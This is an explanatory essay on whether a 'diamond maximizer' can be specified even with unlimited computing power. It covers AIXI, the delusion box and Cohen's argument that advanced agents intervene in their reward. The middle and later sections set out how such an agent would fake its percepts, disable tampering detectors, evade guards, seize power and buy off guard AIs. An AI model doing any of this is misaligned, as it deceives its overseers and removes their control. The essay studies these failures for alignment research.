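# Whether a diamond maximizer can be specified even with unlimited computing power

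## The task and the rules it is set under

The diamond maximizer is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The task is to write a computer program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The programmer may assume a computer with as much speed and memory as the program needs, even if the program would take longer than the age of the universe on any real machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed the problem in April 2015. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, described his own version the same year. Both held that nobody knew how to write the program.

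### The two versions of 2015

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for the full description of an agent that would create as much diamond as it physically could if it ran on an "unphysically large finite computer". Arbital, the online encyclopedia where the problem appeared, explains the phrase in an entry of the same name. According to that entry, clever engineers might get about a googol computations (10 to the power 100) out of our universe. An unphysically large computer could do 10 to the power of a googol, or far more, and still be finite.

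Soares's *MIRI's Approach* (2015) gives a plainer version, in which a computer the size of Jupiter runs Python and has access to the internet and to a number of robotic factories and laboratories. Its goal is to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Soares asked readers to pretend they did not care how the machine made the diamond or what it took apart to get the carbon. He then asked how they would program it, and answered that "we do not yet know how".

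Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nobody yet knows how to write a diamond maximizer. Neither offered a proof that it can't be done, and one working program would refute them. In one sense, such a program almost certainly exists already, among all possible programs. Some list of motor commands, sent to the factories in the right order, would lead to more diamond than any other list. A program that only read out that list would do the job perfectly, but nobody can say which list it is.

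Chess shows what such a refutation would look like. A program that follows every line of play to the end of the game, then picks the move with the best guaranteed result, is short and easy to write. It would play perfectly, but it would never finish on a real computer. This makes it an unbounded solution, a fully written program that would do the task on a hypercomputer, an imagined computer with as much speed and memory as any program needs. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already observed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that unlimited computing makes optimal chess trivial but not driving a car, because defining the driving problem well is already a challenge. Yudkowsky and Soares put making diamond in the same category as driving, which seems odd at first because diamond seems so easy to define.

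### What counts as diamond

The definition on Arbital runs as follows. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, held together by the strong force. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (bonds made by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's utility function, the rule that gives each possible outcome a number for the agent to make as high as possible on average, then adds up time. For every carbon atom, it counts how long the atom spends bonded in this way, by a clock that travels along with the atom. For a whole course of the universe *w*, that comes to

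$$U(w)=\sum_{i}\int \mathbf{1}\big[\text{atom } i \text{ has exactly four carbon neighbours at } \tau\big]\,d\tau$$

where *i* runs over all carbon atoms, τ is the time on atom *i*'s own clock, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. One carat of diamond weighs a fifth of a gram and contains about 10²² atoms. Kept for a year, it is worth roughly 10²² atom-years (a little less, since the atoms on the surface have fewer than four carbon neighbours). Two carats kept for six months are worth the same. An agent with this utility function has a reason to start early and to look after what it has made.

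Yudkowsky left some details open, including the exact meaning of "bonded" and how to count a quantum system that is only partly in the bonded state. He thought any crisp definition would do, provided that people would recognize whatever scores highest as diamond. The definition gives some credit to neopentane, a gas whose molecule has five carbon atoms, with the middle one bonded to the other four. But only that one atom in five counts, while nearly all the atoms in a solid diamond do, so an agent maximizing its score from a limited supply of carbon will build the solid.

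The first draft of the definition had a worse error. According to the revision history on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts a copy of the page, it had each carbon atom bonded to exactly three other carbon atoms, which describes graphite. A machine that followed it would have filled the universe with graphite. A reader asked whether the number should be four, and Yudkowsky corrected it. One comment was enough to fix the error because the definition was short and about physics, so anyone who remembered some chemistry could spot it.

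Yudkowsky chose diamond over paperclips, the field's stock example, because diamond is easier to define crisply, according to the same revision history. It is hard to say in terms of atoms what separates a paperclip from a bent piece of wire, and much harder to say in any terms what a good future for humanity would be. Alignment researchers call this second difficulty the complexity of value. What people care about has no short description, and a program that leaves part of it out may drive that part to a terrible extreme. Someone who heard only this argument could conclude that alignment is difficult because human values are complicated, and that the rest is ordinary engineering.

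The diamond task removes complicated values from the problem, so nobody has to teach the machine about justice or boredom. According to Arbital, it should also remove two familiar ways for a goal to go wrong. One is the unforeseen maximum, an outcome that scores higher than anything the goal's author had in mind. The other is edge instantiation, the tendency of a strong optimizer to satisfy a goal in its most extreme form, which is often one nobody wanted. If the task is still very hard, some of the difficulty must come from something other than human values.

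### What would count as success

A first attempt at the program might be two lines of Python:

```
def choose(history):
    return max(ACTIONS, key=lambda a: expected(diamond, history, a))
```

The history is the sequence of the agent's actions and percepts so far, where a percept is one item of sensory input, such as a camera frame. The program calculates how much diamond to expect after each available action and returns the action with the highest expected amount. This adequately describes what is wanted, but running the program produces an error because nobody has defined `expected` or `diamond`.

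A solution has to define both, and whatever they depend on, in operations a computer can carry out. A plan to "learn what diamond is from the internet" is allowed only if it comes with the code that does the learning and some reason to think that the code ends up with diamond and nothing else. The program can take absurdly long to run, and the agent can be ruthless, since the task excludes every other concern. But the result has to be physical diamond, made of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours each, in about the largest quantity any agent could produce. A high number in the computer's memory doesn't count, and neither does a convincing picture of diamond on the agent's camera.

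For `expected`, there is a well-known candidate.

### AIXI

AIXI is Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. In another Arbital page of the same year, Yudkowsky (2015) compared it to the perfect rolling sphere of physics, which is unrealistic but should be understood before any messier case. AIXI matters here because it completely describes an agent that starts with no knowledge of its world, learns about it and acts well in it, and the only thing missing is the computing power to run it.

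*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that works in cycles. In cycle *k*, the agent takes an action *aₖ*, such as moving a limb. The environment then returns a percept, which consists of an observation *oₖ*, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward *rₖ*. Rewards can be rare. In chess, they might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The agent tries to collect as much total reward as it can up to a final cycle *m*.

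The agent does not know what its environment is, so it considers every program *q* that takes in the agent's actions and puts out percepts. These programs are its hypotheses. It drops any hypothesis whose output disagrees with the history and gives each of the rest a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. The weight equals the probability of writing that program by tossing a coin for every bit, which for a particular ten-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. This weighting is the simplicity prior, a version of Occam's razor. It favours short explanations but never gives a long one a weight of exactly zero.

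The whole agent fits on a line:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big]\sum_{q\in Q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *eᵢ* is the whole percept of cycle *i*, observation and reward together, and *Q* is the set of programs that output the percepts *e₁* to *eₘ* when given the actions *a₁* to *aₘ*. The formula is easiest to read from the right. For each imagined future, a particular sequence of actions and percepts up to cycle *m*, the last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce exactly those percepts, including the ones the agent has already received. The square bracket is the total reward in that future. The sums further left average over the percepts that might come, and each "max" assumes that the agent will choose its best action at that point, knowing what it will have perceived by then. The "arg max" at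 the far left returns the first action of the best plan.

As a small example of the formula, suppose the agent can pull a left or right lever and only two hypotheses remain. Real hypotheses would be far longer than these.

| Hypothesis | Length | Weight | Share of total weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |

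If one cycle remains, pulling left is worth 1 for certain and pulling right is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent pulls left.

With two cycles to go, the best choice changes. Pulling left earns 1 and teaches the agent nothing, since both hypotheses predict the same reward. The best it can do afterwards is pull left again, for a total of 2. Pulling right first shows the agent which hypothesis is true. Under A it gets 0 and then switches to left, for a total of 1. Under B it gets 4 and pulls right again, for a total of 8. The expected total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, so the agent pulls right. The formula contains no explicit instruction to experiment, but the agent does so whenever the information is worth more than the reward it gives up.

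(The formula uses the raw weights, 1/8 and 1/32, where the example uses shares. Dividing everything by the same total does not change which action comes out on top.)

AIXI is the best possible agent only on average, and it does not get the highest reward in every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, explains that no other agent can get a higher average reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity.

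### The finite version

No computer can run AIXI, because its formula depends on which programs produce which percepts, and no general method can identify all the programs that run forever without producing their next one. According to Hutter, AIXI is limit-computable when its lifetime is finite, meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though nobody watching could tell when it had settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that in the general case AIXI is by default not even limit-computable, partly because it is so hard to determine whether two actions are exactly tied, and that even an approximately optimal policy is undecidable.

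AIXI itself needs a hypercomputer in the strong sense, a machine that can compute uncomputable functions, but Yudkowsky's task allows only a finite one. AIXI-tl, whose construction Hutter gave in full, can run on a finite machine because it limits programs to length *l* and to time *t* in each cycle. Each program is a whole policy, a rule for choosing actions, and must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to earn.

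Policies that overestimate their own value would ruin this, so before the first cycle the algorithm writes out every possible proof up to a certain length and keeps only the policies proven never to do so. It then runs all the remaining policies in every cycle, cuts off any that exceed the time limit, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The computing time per cycle is of the order of *t* × 2ˡ. With *l* at 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. Neither a computer the size of Jupiter nor the googol computations that our universe might offer would be enough to complete one cycle.

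A short LessWrong entry describes AIXI-tl slightly differently, as AIXI with limits on its hypotheses. Hutter considered something close to that but set it aside because it only guarantees an agent better than other brute-force planners, which play poor chess in any reasonable time. The difference doesn't matter for the diamond task, because both versions are finished programs for a finite computer, and both show how to fill in `expected` as long as the quantity can be computed from the percepts. An early draft of Yudkowsky's page made the same comparison, noting that AIXI-tl has a known implementation but only maximizes a function of sensory data.

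### The full task and the simplified version

AIXI is also defined in an unusual setting. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, calls a setup "Cartesian" if sensory information enters the agent, motor commands leave it, and nothing else crosses the boundary. In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two separate computers, and neither can access the other's working memory. People have no such boundary. A mushroom can change how somebody thinks, and an anvil dropped on someone's head not only produces the sight of an anvil but also ends all later perception, as Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Cartesian agent*. The environment can affect a physical computer in the same ways.

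The task as first stated is about a physical computer, in a universe that may hold other agents, and this brings in a whole family of further problems:

- An agent that has no model of itself may destroy its own computer, because none of its hypotheses connects the damage with the end of its own thinking (the anvil problem).
- If the agent can rewrite its own code, it needs some assurance that the new version will still pursue diamond (reflective stability).
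- It needs the same assurance about any machines it builds to work on its behalf, for example on other planets (the problem of subagents).
- Where other agents can predict it, the outcome depends on what they expect it to choose as well as on what its action causes, and there is no agreed rule for choosing in such cases (Newcomblike problems, after the physicist William Newcomb).
- Even an enormous computer cannot calculate in advance everything that another enormous computer will do, so the agent has to estimate the results of calculations that it hasn't finished (logical uncertainty).
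- An agent that is part of the world has to form hypotheses about a world with itself inside, and work out where in it its percepts arise (naturalized induction).

Recent papers have made progress on this list. AIXI only considers computable environments and is itself incomputable, so none of its hypotheses can contain AIXI. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, get round this with agents that predict their own actions along with their percepts, as parts of one universe. These agents rely on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. When two copies of such an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, each can take its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, and so cooperate. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers a robot whose memory suffers radiation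 damage in certain rooms of a nuclear site. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's agent can learn to expect its own mistakes, although he has marked his main theorem about it as broken. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer that runs the agent as one of its computations. The agents in the first two papers still maximize reward, so they help with the items on the list but leave `diamond` undefined.

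Yudkowsky's simplified version removes everything on the list. He calls it the unreflective diamond maximizer. It is a hypercomputer behind a Cartesian border, in a universe where the agent affects things only through what its actions cause and no one is around to predict it. LessWrong's *ontology identification* describes this as our own universe with the addition of a single hypercomputer that nothing can penetrate. The agent inside can't drop an anvil on itself, and it never has to predict the output of an equally powerful rival. Its commands still reach real factories, and the carbon outside still obeys the true laws of physics, whatever they turn out to be.

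It makes little difference whether the sealed machine is infinite and runs AIXI or merely enormous and runs AIXI-tl. Either way, learning and planning are taken care of. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that the main remaining difficulty was ontology identification, which means finding the things a goal is about inside a model of the world whose form nobody knew when they wrote the goal. The simplified version is the easiest form of the task and the fairest one for testing a program. AIXI fits it exactly, except that it maximizes reward instead of diamond.

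## Giving the program a reward or a camera

The quickest way to get a diamond maximizer out of AIXI is to leave the agent as it is and give it percepts that carry information about diamond. Someone who can recognize diamond could supply the reward by hand, or the programmer could replace the reward with another quantity computed from the history. Either way, nobody has to explain to the program what a carbon atom is. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011) gives another advantage, which is that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same however much the agent's picture of the world changes. If physicists discovered that atoms are made of something stranger than they thought, a camera frame would still be a grid of pixels.

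### The button and the camera

In AIXI's formula, the square bracket holds the total reward. The programmer can put any other computable function of the history in its place and leave the rest alone. Here are two candidates:

```
def button_utility(history):
    return sum(p.reward for p in history.percepts)

def camera_utility(history):
    return sum(count_diamonds(p.image) for p in history.percepts)
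```

For the button program, a supervisor watches the factories and presses a button whenever they produce diamond. Each press sends a reward of 1 down a wire to the computer. The camera program needs no supervisor, because `count_diamonds` is an image classifier. Suppose it is as good as the best jeweller at telling photographs of diamonds from other photographs. Both programs would run, unlike the two-line attempt, which left `diamond` undefined.

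Arbital's *Environmental goals* discusses the same arrangement with a more modest goal, putting one apricot on a plate, and lists four ways it could go wrong. All four also apply to diamond. The agent could make fakes from a material such as cubic zirconia, a gemstone substitute that contains no carbon, and a supervisor looking through a window might reward a heap of it. The agent could take control of the button and hold it down with a weight. It could rewire the button so that the computer receives a 1 even when nobody presses it, or take over the input where the signal arrives. `button_utility` gives all of these the same score as real diamond, because they produce the same percepts.

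A goal based on camera images is even easier to satisfy. According to LessWrong, AIXI would do something like build a helper machine that seizes its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. If a frame has room for 10,000 recognizable diamonds, the highest possible score per frame is 10,000, and a printed photograph can reach it. Real diamonds could too, but the agent would have to find carbon, press it into diamonds and keep them in view.

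Even an agent that never cheated would fail to maximize diamonds. A percept holds a limited number of bits, so the score it can represent has a maximum. Once real diamonds filled the camera's view, making more would not raise the camera program's score, and nearly all the carbon in the universe would stay as it was. The button program has a similar limit of one reward per cycle.

A trial run would probably not expose the problem. Arbital sketches a toy version, untested when the page was written, in which the programmers first restrict the agent's actions, for example by clipping every number it outputs to between 0 and 0.5. Within those limits, the agent can get reward only by bringing about what the programmers want, so they see the right result every time they give a reward. When they later lift the limits, some of the newly available actions produce reward more easily. The trial can't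 reveal this in advance because a robot arm too short to reach the button produces the same test results as one that would never touch it.

### Why the box has to be indestructible

Soares, writing for MIRI, described a setting in which this kind of program does work. In his example, an indestructible box displays a picture and some questions about it, receives the answers, scores them and starts again. A finite version of AIXI connected to that box would become extremely good at answering. It would choose the answers with the highest predicted scores under its surviving hypotheses about the box.

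The agent runs each hypothesis and uses only the score it predicts, so how the score is produced doesn't affect the agent's choice. If the box can break, the agent's search through every plan will include one that pries the box open and permanently sets the score to its maximum. No amount of correct answering can beat that, so the agent will very likely pick that plan.

A chess program doesn't have this problem because it searches a game whose rules are fixed in its code, and no move can change what counts as checkmate. A diamond maximizer would avoid the problem too if a programmer wrote a toy universe with known laws, had the code count the simulated carbon bonds, and sealed the whole thing in an unbreakable box. Brute force would then fill the toy universe with simulated diamond. But the task is to make physical diamond, so the agent's actions have to affect physical matter, which includes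 the button, the camera and the cable.

The simplified version of the task includes an impenetrable computer, but this doesn't help, because the barrier protects only the agent's calculations, and its percepts come from outside. The barrier would also have to enclose an instrument that tracks all the carbon in the universe and cannot receive false evidence about it. An unbreakable camera is not enough, because it would still film a false scene placed in front of it.

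### The delusion box

The general form of the problem dates from 2011, when Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, took an agent patterned on AIXI and gave it control over its own inputs. They split the world into two parts. The inner environment receives the agent's ordinary actions and produces an observation $o^e_t$ at each step *t*. That observation then goes through a delusion box before the agent receives it:

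$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent chooses the function *d*, which turns one observation into another. Each action therefore has two parts: a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start, *d* leaves observations unchanged, and the agent doesn't know that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent explores until it assigns a high enough probability to the existence of a box for the argument to work.

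The rigged wire and the photograph in front of the lens are both settings of *d*. Cubic zirconia is a different kind of failure, since it changes the objects being observed without tampering with the signal. Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box.

| Agent | What raises its utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward in the percept | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
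| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Yes, to make the observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses as possible | Not consistently |

The button program is a reward-seeker, and the camera program closely resembles the goal-seeker, whose utility also depends only on what it observes. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems, and some steps are informal, but the two calculations that matter most for a diamond maximizer are short enough to check.

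#### The reward-seeker

Write *P*(DB) for the probability that the agent gives to the existence of a delusion box, and *r* for the average reward per step that it expects without using one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 per step provided that the box exists. Ignoring anything it might earn otherwise, the attempt is worth at least *P*(DB). If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets *r* in a world that has one. In a world without one, it can't get more than 1. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

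$$P(DB)>P(DB)\cdot r+\big(1-P(DB)\big)\cdot 1$$

Collecting the terms in *P*(DB) gives *P*(DB) × (2 − *r*) > 1, or

$$P(DB)>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, when *r* = 0.5, and 1/1.1, or about 0.91, when *r* = 0.9. An agent that does well by honest work has to be more confident about the box before it switches, but for any *r* below 1 it will switch once it is confident enough.

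These figures are upper limits, and the agent may well switch earlier. The derivation assumes the worst about the box, since a failed attempt earns nothing at any step while honest work in a world without a box pays perfectly. Suppose instead that a failed attempt costs the reward of one step, after which the agent goes back to work at the usual rate *r*. With *m* steps left, trying the box is worth *P*(DB)·*m* + (1 − *P*(DB))·(*m* − 1)·*r*, and honest work is worth *m*·*r*. Trying is then better when

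$$P(DB)>\frac{r}{m(1-r)+r}$$

Ring and Orseau did not work out this case, but it makes a large difference:

| Average reward *r* without the box | Ring and Orseau's limit | Threshold if a failed try costs one step of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

An agent with a long future should try the box even if it thinks the box probably isn't there, for the same reason that the agent with two levers pulled the unpromising one first.

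#### The goal-seeker

The goal-seeker gets a utility of 1 on a single occasion, when its observations satisfy the goal, and each step of delay halves the value. A goal that takes *n* steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ. Say that the shortest sequence of observations that would satisfy the goal has *n* symbols, one per step, and that the honest plan takes *l* steps. Faking the observations is worth at least *P*(DB) × 2⁻ⁿ, and the honest plan is worth at most 2⁻ˡ whether or not there is a box. The agent uses the box no later than when

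$$P(DB)>2^{\,n-l}$$

For a faked observation of 10 symbols and an honest plan of 15 steps, the threshold is 2⁻⁵, or about 3%, so an agent that thinks there is a 4% chance of a delusion box will pursue it. The honest plan is likely to be longer than the fake, because turning carbon into diamond takes furnaces, presses and supplies, while a picture of the finished diamond could fit in a few frames. If the two were equally long, the threshold would be 1 and the agent would have no reason, on this argument, to cheat.

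#### The other two agents

The prediction-seeker uses the box because its surroundings are hard to predict and a constant signal is easy to predict. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the total weight of the remaining hypotheses, so an agent in a world of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ might make about 1,000 mistakes before it learned that world in detail. The class of all worlds that contain a delusion box weighs more than any one of them. If the class has weight 2⁻⁵⁰, the agent can work out that it has a box after about 50 mistakes. It then uses the box to show itself a constant signal and stops making mistakes.

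This blinds it, and usually the goal-seeker too, because both have to overwrite what they observe. The reward-seeker has to change only the reward number, so it can still watch the world through the rest of its percepts, including anyone coming to repair the wire. Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can rewrite the agent's code. They argued that in a simple case of this kind, the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. A sealed computer would remove the threat to the code, but the agent would still have to defend the wire.

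The knowledge-seeker is the exception. Its utility is higher the less total weight remains, at some distant future step, on the hypotheses that agree with its history. If it programs the box, it already knows what the box will show, so it learns nothing about the world behind it and can't rule out any of the worlds that contain such a box, however long it watches. If it observes the real world instead, it can keep ruling out worlds until little more than the true one is left. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows its true environment and plans accordingly, and they expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker might be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence.

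A knowledge-seeking agent's utility function can depend on percepts alone without leading the agent to fool itself, but it places no value on diamond itself. The first crystal that the agent grows might be informative, but the trillionth would teach it nothing new, and the agent would probably learn more by burning it or by leaving the carbon in a rainforest. To make a knowledge-seeker produce diamond, the programmer would have to add diamond to its utility function. If the addition is a count of diamonds in the camera image, the agent again has a reason to use the box to fool itself.

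### Punishments, guards and extra sensors

Penalizing tampering does not deter an agent that can also disable the tampering detector. Suppose a detector sends a second signal, *Q*, whenever something interferes with the reward, and each such signal subtracts 100 points from the agent's total. Honest work earns 0.5 per step. Tampering with the reward alone earns 1 − 100 = −99, so the penalty deters this, but tampering with both the reward and the detector earns 1. A larger penalty would not help, because an agent that disables the detector first never receives it. Arbital makes the general point that an agent with a wide enough range of actions will eventually be able to interfere with *Q* as well.

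The same page suggests using *Q* as a teaching aid. The programmers would repeatedly widen the agent's range of action, each time opening up a new and easier way to cheat. For the first several rounds, *Q* would mark the cheating as fake. Then they would switch *Q* off and see whether the agent had learned to leave the reward alone in general. Yudkowsky thought this was worth trying, and closer to something programmers could test with existing tools than most of the alternatives. He worried that the agent might learn only to avoid causing interference itself. If somebody else started meddling with the button, he had less hope that the agent would go on producing apricots.

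Guarding the button has a more measurable effect. If a guard can switch the agent off for good after a failed attempt, an agent that fails loses all its future reward. Trying is worth *P* × 1 per step, where *P* is now the chance of success, and honest work is worth *r*, so the agent holds back until *P* is greater than *r*. With *r* = 0.9, it wouldn't try until it had better than a 90% chance of getting past the guard. That may be good enough for a weak agent, but the diamond task assumes the strongest planner that a computer could run, and the guard may only delay that agent's attempt.

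In Ring and Orseau's model, adding sensors doesn't prevent the agent from faking its observations, because the observation already stands for everything the agent receives, and *d* acts on all of it. A photograph that fools a camera won't fool a set of scales or an X-ray machine, so the agent has to fake their readings too. This takes more work, but less than converting galaxies into diamond.

Someone could also try to bargain with the agent. *Reward button alignment* considers agents with a brain-like design and compares the button to an addictive drug. After a few presses, such an agent will generally want more, and the person who controls the button can ask for something in return. This works only as long as the agent needs that person to press the button. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes a similar drawback when the agent instead learns its reward from human feedback.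 People can correct mistakes in the reward as they find them, but an agent that acts while it is still learning can manipulate their feedback.

### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) write in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that reinforcement learning, in which AI agents learn from rewards, "gives an agent a dangerous incentive". The agent can benefit from gaining power because power lets it intervene in its own reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue more broadly that any agent that learns its goal from what it observes can never separate the message from what the message is about. If people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and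 no observation could refute this.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the reasoning using an imaginary magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 and is always correct. In his example the number shows how good the world is, but it could also show what fraction of the possible diamond exists. The box removes every measurement problem, but the number still has to get into the computer, so somebody points a camera at the box and runs the image through a program that reads digits.

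The agent now has two explanations for its rewards. On the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal model, it equals the number that the camera sees. Both fit everything that has happened so far, and the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper in front of the lens:

| | Box shows | Camera sees | Distal model predicts | Proximal model predicts | Reward received |
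|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| With a paper marked "1" | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Once the test rules out the distal model, the agent does best by keeping a 1 in front of the camera forever and preventing anyone from interfering. A perfectly accurate box doesn't prevent this. Making the box indestructible wouldn't either, unless the protection extended along the whole path from the box to the computer.

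The argument needs six assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, including where its reward comes from.
- It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and runs an experiment if the information is worth the cost.
- It does not start out regarding the distal model as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
- Experiments that would tell the two apart are cheap.
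- The actions available to it include some way of gaining enough power to secure its reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent will beat a much less capable opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the requirements on hypotheses and planning by definition. For other designs, Cohen has argued that an advanced agent would fail at certain tasks if it could not test rival models of what leads to reward. A universe with robotic factories probably provides the easy experiments and the route to power. The remaining question is the relative plausibility of the two models, which AIXI judges by program length.

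When a failed try costs one step and *r* = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(*m* + 1), so an agent with a million steps left will run the test if it gives the proximal model more than about one chance in a million. If the distal model is 10 bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight, and the agent will run the test only if it has more than 1,024 steps left. Each additional bit doubles that number. At 100 bits it is about 10³⁰ steps, and the agent might as well treat the distal model as certain.

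Cohen accepts that his argument fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a planet, a computer and people who could be induced to tamper with it. But an agent that has to run factories already needs a detailed model of cameras and cables, so the hypothesis that its reward comes from the camera takes few extra bits to specify.

The hosts of Hear This Idea asked whether people could widen the gap on purpose, for example by holding up the paper themselves a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal for this, such as a button that means "this reward is wrong". The proximal model would then become "the number that the camera sees, unless someone presses that button", which is only slightly longer. He did not rule out that many such tricks together could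 add enough complexity, and said he would be interested to see people try. To specify a diamond maximizer this way, someone would still have to show that the tricks cover every point at which the agent could interfere.

The hosts also asked why the agent would act on the outside world when it could overwrite the number in its own memory. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so it would also need to secure the computer. It would keep adding defences, against comets for example, even if they only cut the risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million. In the diamond task, the barrier keeps the agent from reaching the number in memory, but the same reasoning applies to the camera. The agent could use a lot of carbon to protect the camera instead of turning it into diamond.

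Using other advanced AI systems as guards would not reassure Cohen. Each guard would also seize control of its own reward if it could, so the strongest agent could offer the others maximal reward permanently, and they would have no reason to refuse.

He is more hopeful about agents with short horizons. If an agent cares only about the next hour's reward, taking over the world is not worth the time, although it might still manage to break the clock that marks the end of the hour. One design seals the agent in a room with a human operator and counts only the rewards that arrive before the door opens. Another is a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts. It avoids anything drastically new, because some hypothesis will always predict a bad outcome.

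These ideas may be good for someone who wants a safe assistant. They don't help with making as much diamond as possible, because that has never happened before and takes much longer than an hour. A takeover is also acceptable in the diamond task, as long as its purpose is to make diamond.

Other critics doubt that trained systems pursue reward. Their doubt is about what training produces, so it doesn't apply to the button program, which has the sum of rewards written into its code.

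Cohen said that if the agent could be certain of the distal model, it would try to raise the number on the box, and since the box is always right, it would do what people wanted. The corresponding program for diamond needs a utility function that depends on the diamond and not on the picture. In principle, a function of the history could do this, because the history includes the agent's own actions. If the agent has just put a photograph in front of the lens, `camera_utility` could score the frame as zero.

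But the function would have to do this for every possible trick, which means working out from the whole history what is actually happening outside. A commenter in *The problem with AIXI* argued that a utility function limited to a sensory channel is either wrong or has "a second induction system hidden inside it". AIXI already has one induction system, its weighted collection of hypotheses about the world, and calculating the amount of diamond from those hypotheses would be simpler.

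## Scoring the modelled world instead of the percepts

An agent with a model-based utility function first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes its utility from what the model contains. Hibbard (2012) proposed this design in *Model-based Utility Functions*, using his dogs as an example of how people care about things they can't currently see. The dogs are out of sight while he writes, but he is fairly sure they are in the kitchen, and since he can't hear them, he supposes they are resting. He judges their happiness from his mental picture of the house, not from what he perceives at that moment, so he would avoid a delusion that left him wrong about them.

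In the first step, the agent looks for the program *q* that best explains its history *h*:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_{q}\;P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$$

Here |*q*| is the length of the program and *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that it would produce the percepts in *h*, given the agent's actions. Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, these programs can contain random steps, and the agent keeps only the best one. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 would produce these observations with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin would produce them with probability 0.125, so the agent prefers it if it is even one bit shorter.

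Call the winning program *q₀*. It usually allows many different courses of events behind the same percepts. Write *z* for one of these, meaning a complete record of the program's internal states. The second step averages over them:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

For a diamond maximizer, the last factor would be the amount of diamond that exists in *z*. As a program, this comes to:

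```
def model_utility(history):
    model = most_probable_model(history)
    return sum(probability(z, history, model) * count_diamond(z, model)
               for z in possible_state_histories(model, history))
```

A hypercomputer can handle everything here except `count_diamond`, which nobody has defined yet.

### One image, two scores

The left-hand side of Hibbard's formula is *u*(*h*), so this utility is still a function of the history. The agent has no new access to the world, and the model is calculated from the history. The proposal only changes which function of the history the programmer uses, but the new function makes full use of the actions recorded in the history.

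Say that an agent has just run a diamond press. The press makes five carats if it works and nothing if it fails, and each is equally likely. The agent's camera correctly shows whether there is a crystal in the press 98% of the time. An image of a crystal now arrives. What it is worth depends on what the agent did beforehand:

| Action before the image arrived | Chance of this image if the press worked | Chance of this image if it failed | Probability that the press worked | Utility |
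|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed the camera at the press | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.9 carats |
| Put a photograph of a crystal in front of the lens | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 carats |

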